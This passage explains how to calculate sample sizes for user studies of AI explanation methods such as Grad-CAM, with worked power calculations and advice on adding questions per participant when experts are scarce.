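SD is the standard deviation of accuracy between people, and the difference is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. In the dog study, the standard deviation was between 9 and 11 points with 30 questions per person. Taking 10 points, and an improvement of 5 points:

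2 × 7.84 × 100 / 25 = 62.7

The study therefore needs 63 people in each group, or 251 to detect an improvement of 2.5 points. The ImageNet study of Nguyen and colleagues had just over 30 people per group and a standard deviation of about 8 points, so by the same formula it could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Its tie between Grad-CAM and the label alone doesn't rule out a smaller benefit or harm.

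When experts are scarce, asking each one more questions reduces the number needed. At 60% accuracy, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 9 points over 30 questions, so most of the 10-point spread comes from the short test rather than differences between people. With 60 questions each, the spread should fall to just under 8 points, and 38 people per group would be enough. Detecting a change in over-reliance takes more people, because only questions with wrong labels count. If half of 30 questions have wrong labels, the builder needs nearly twice as many participants as for overall accuracy.
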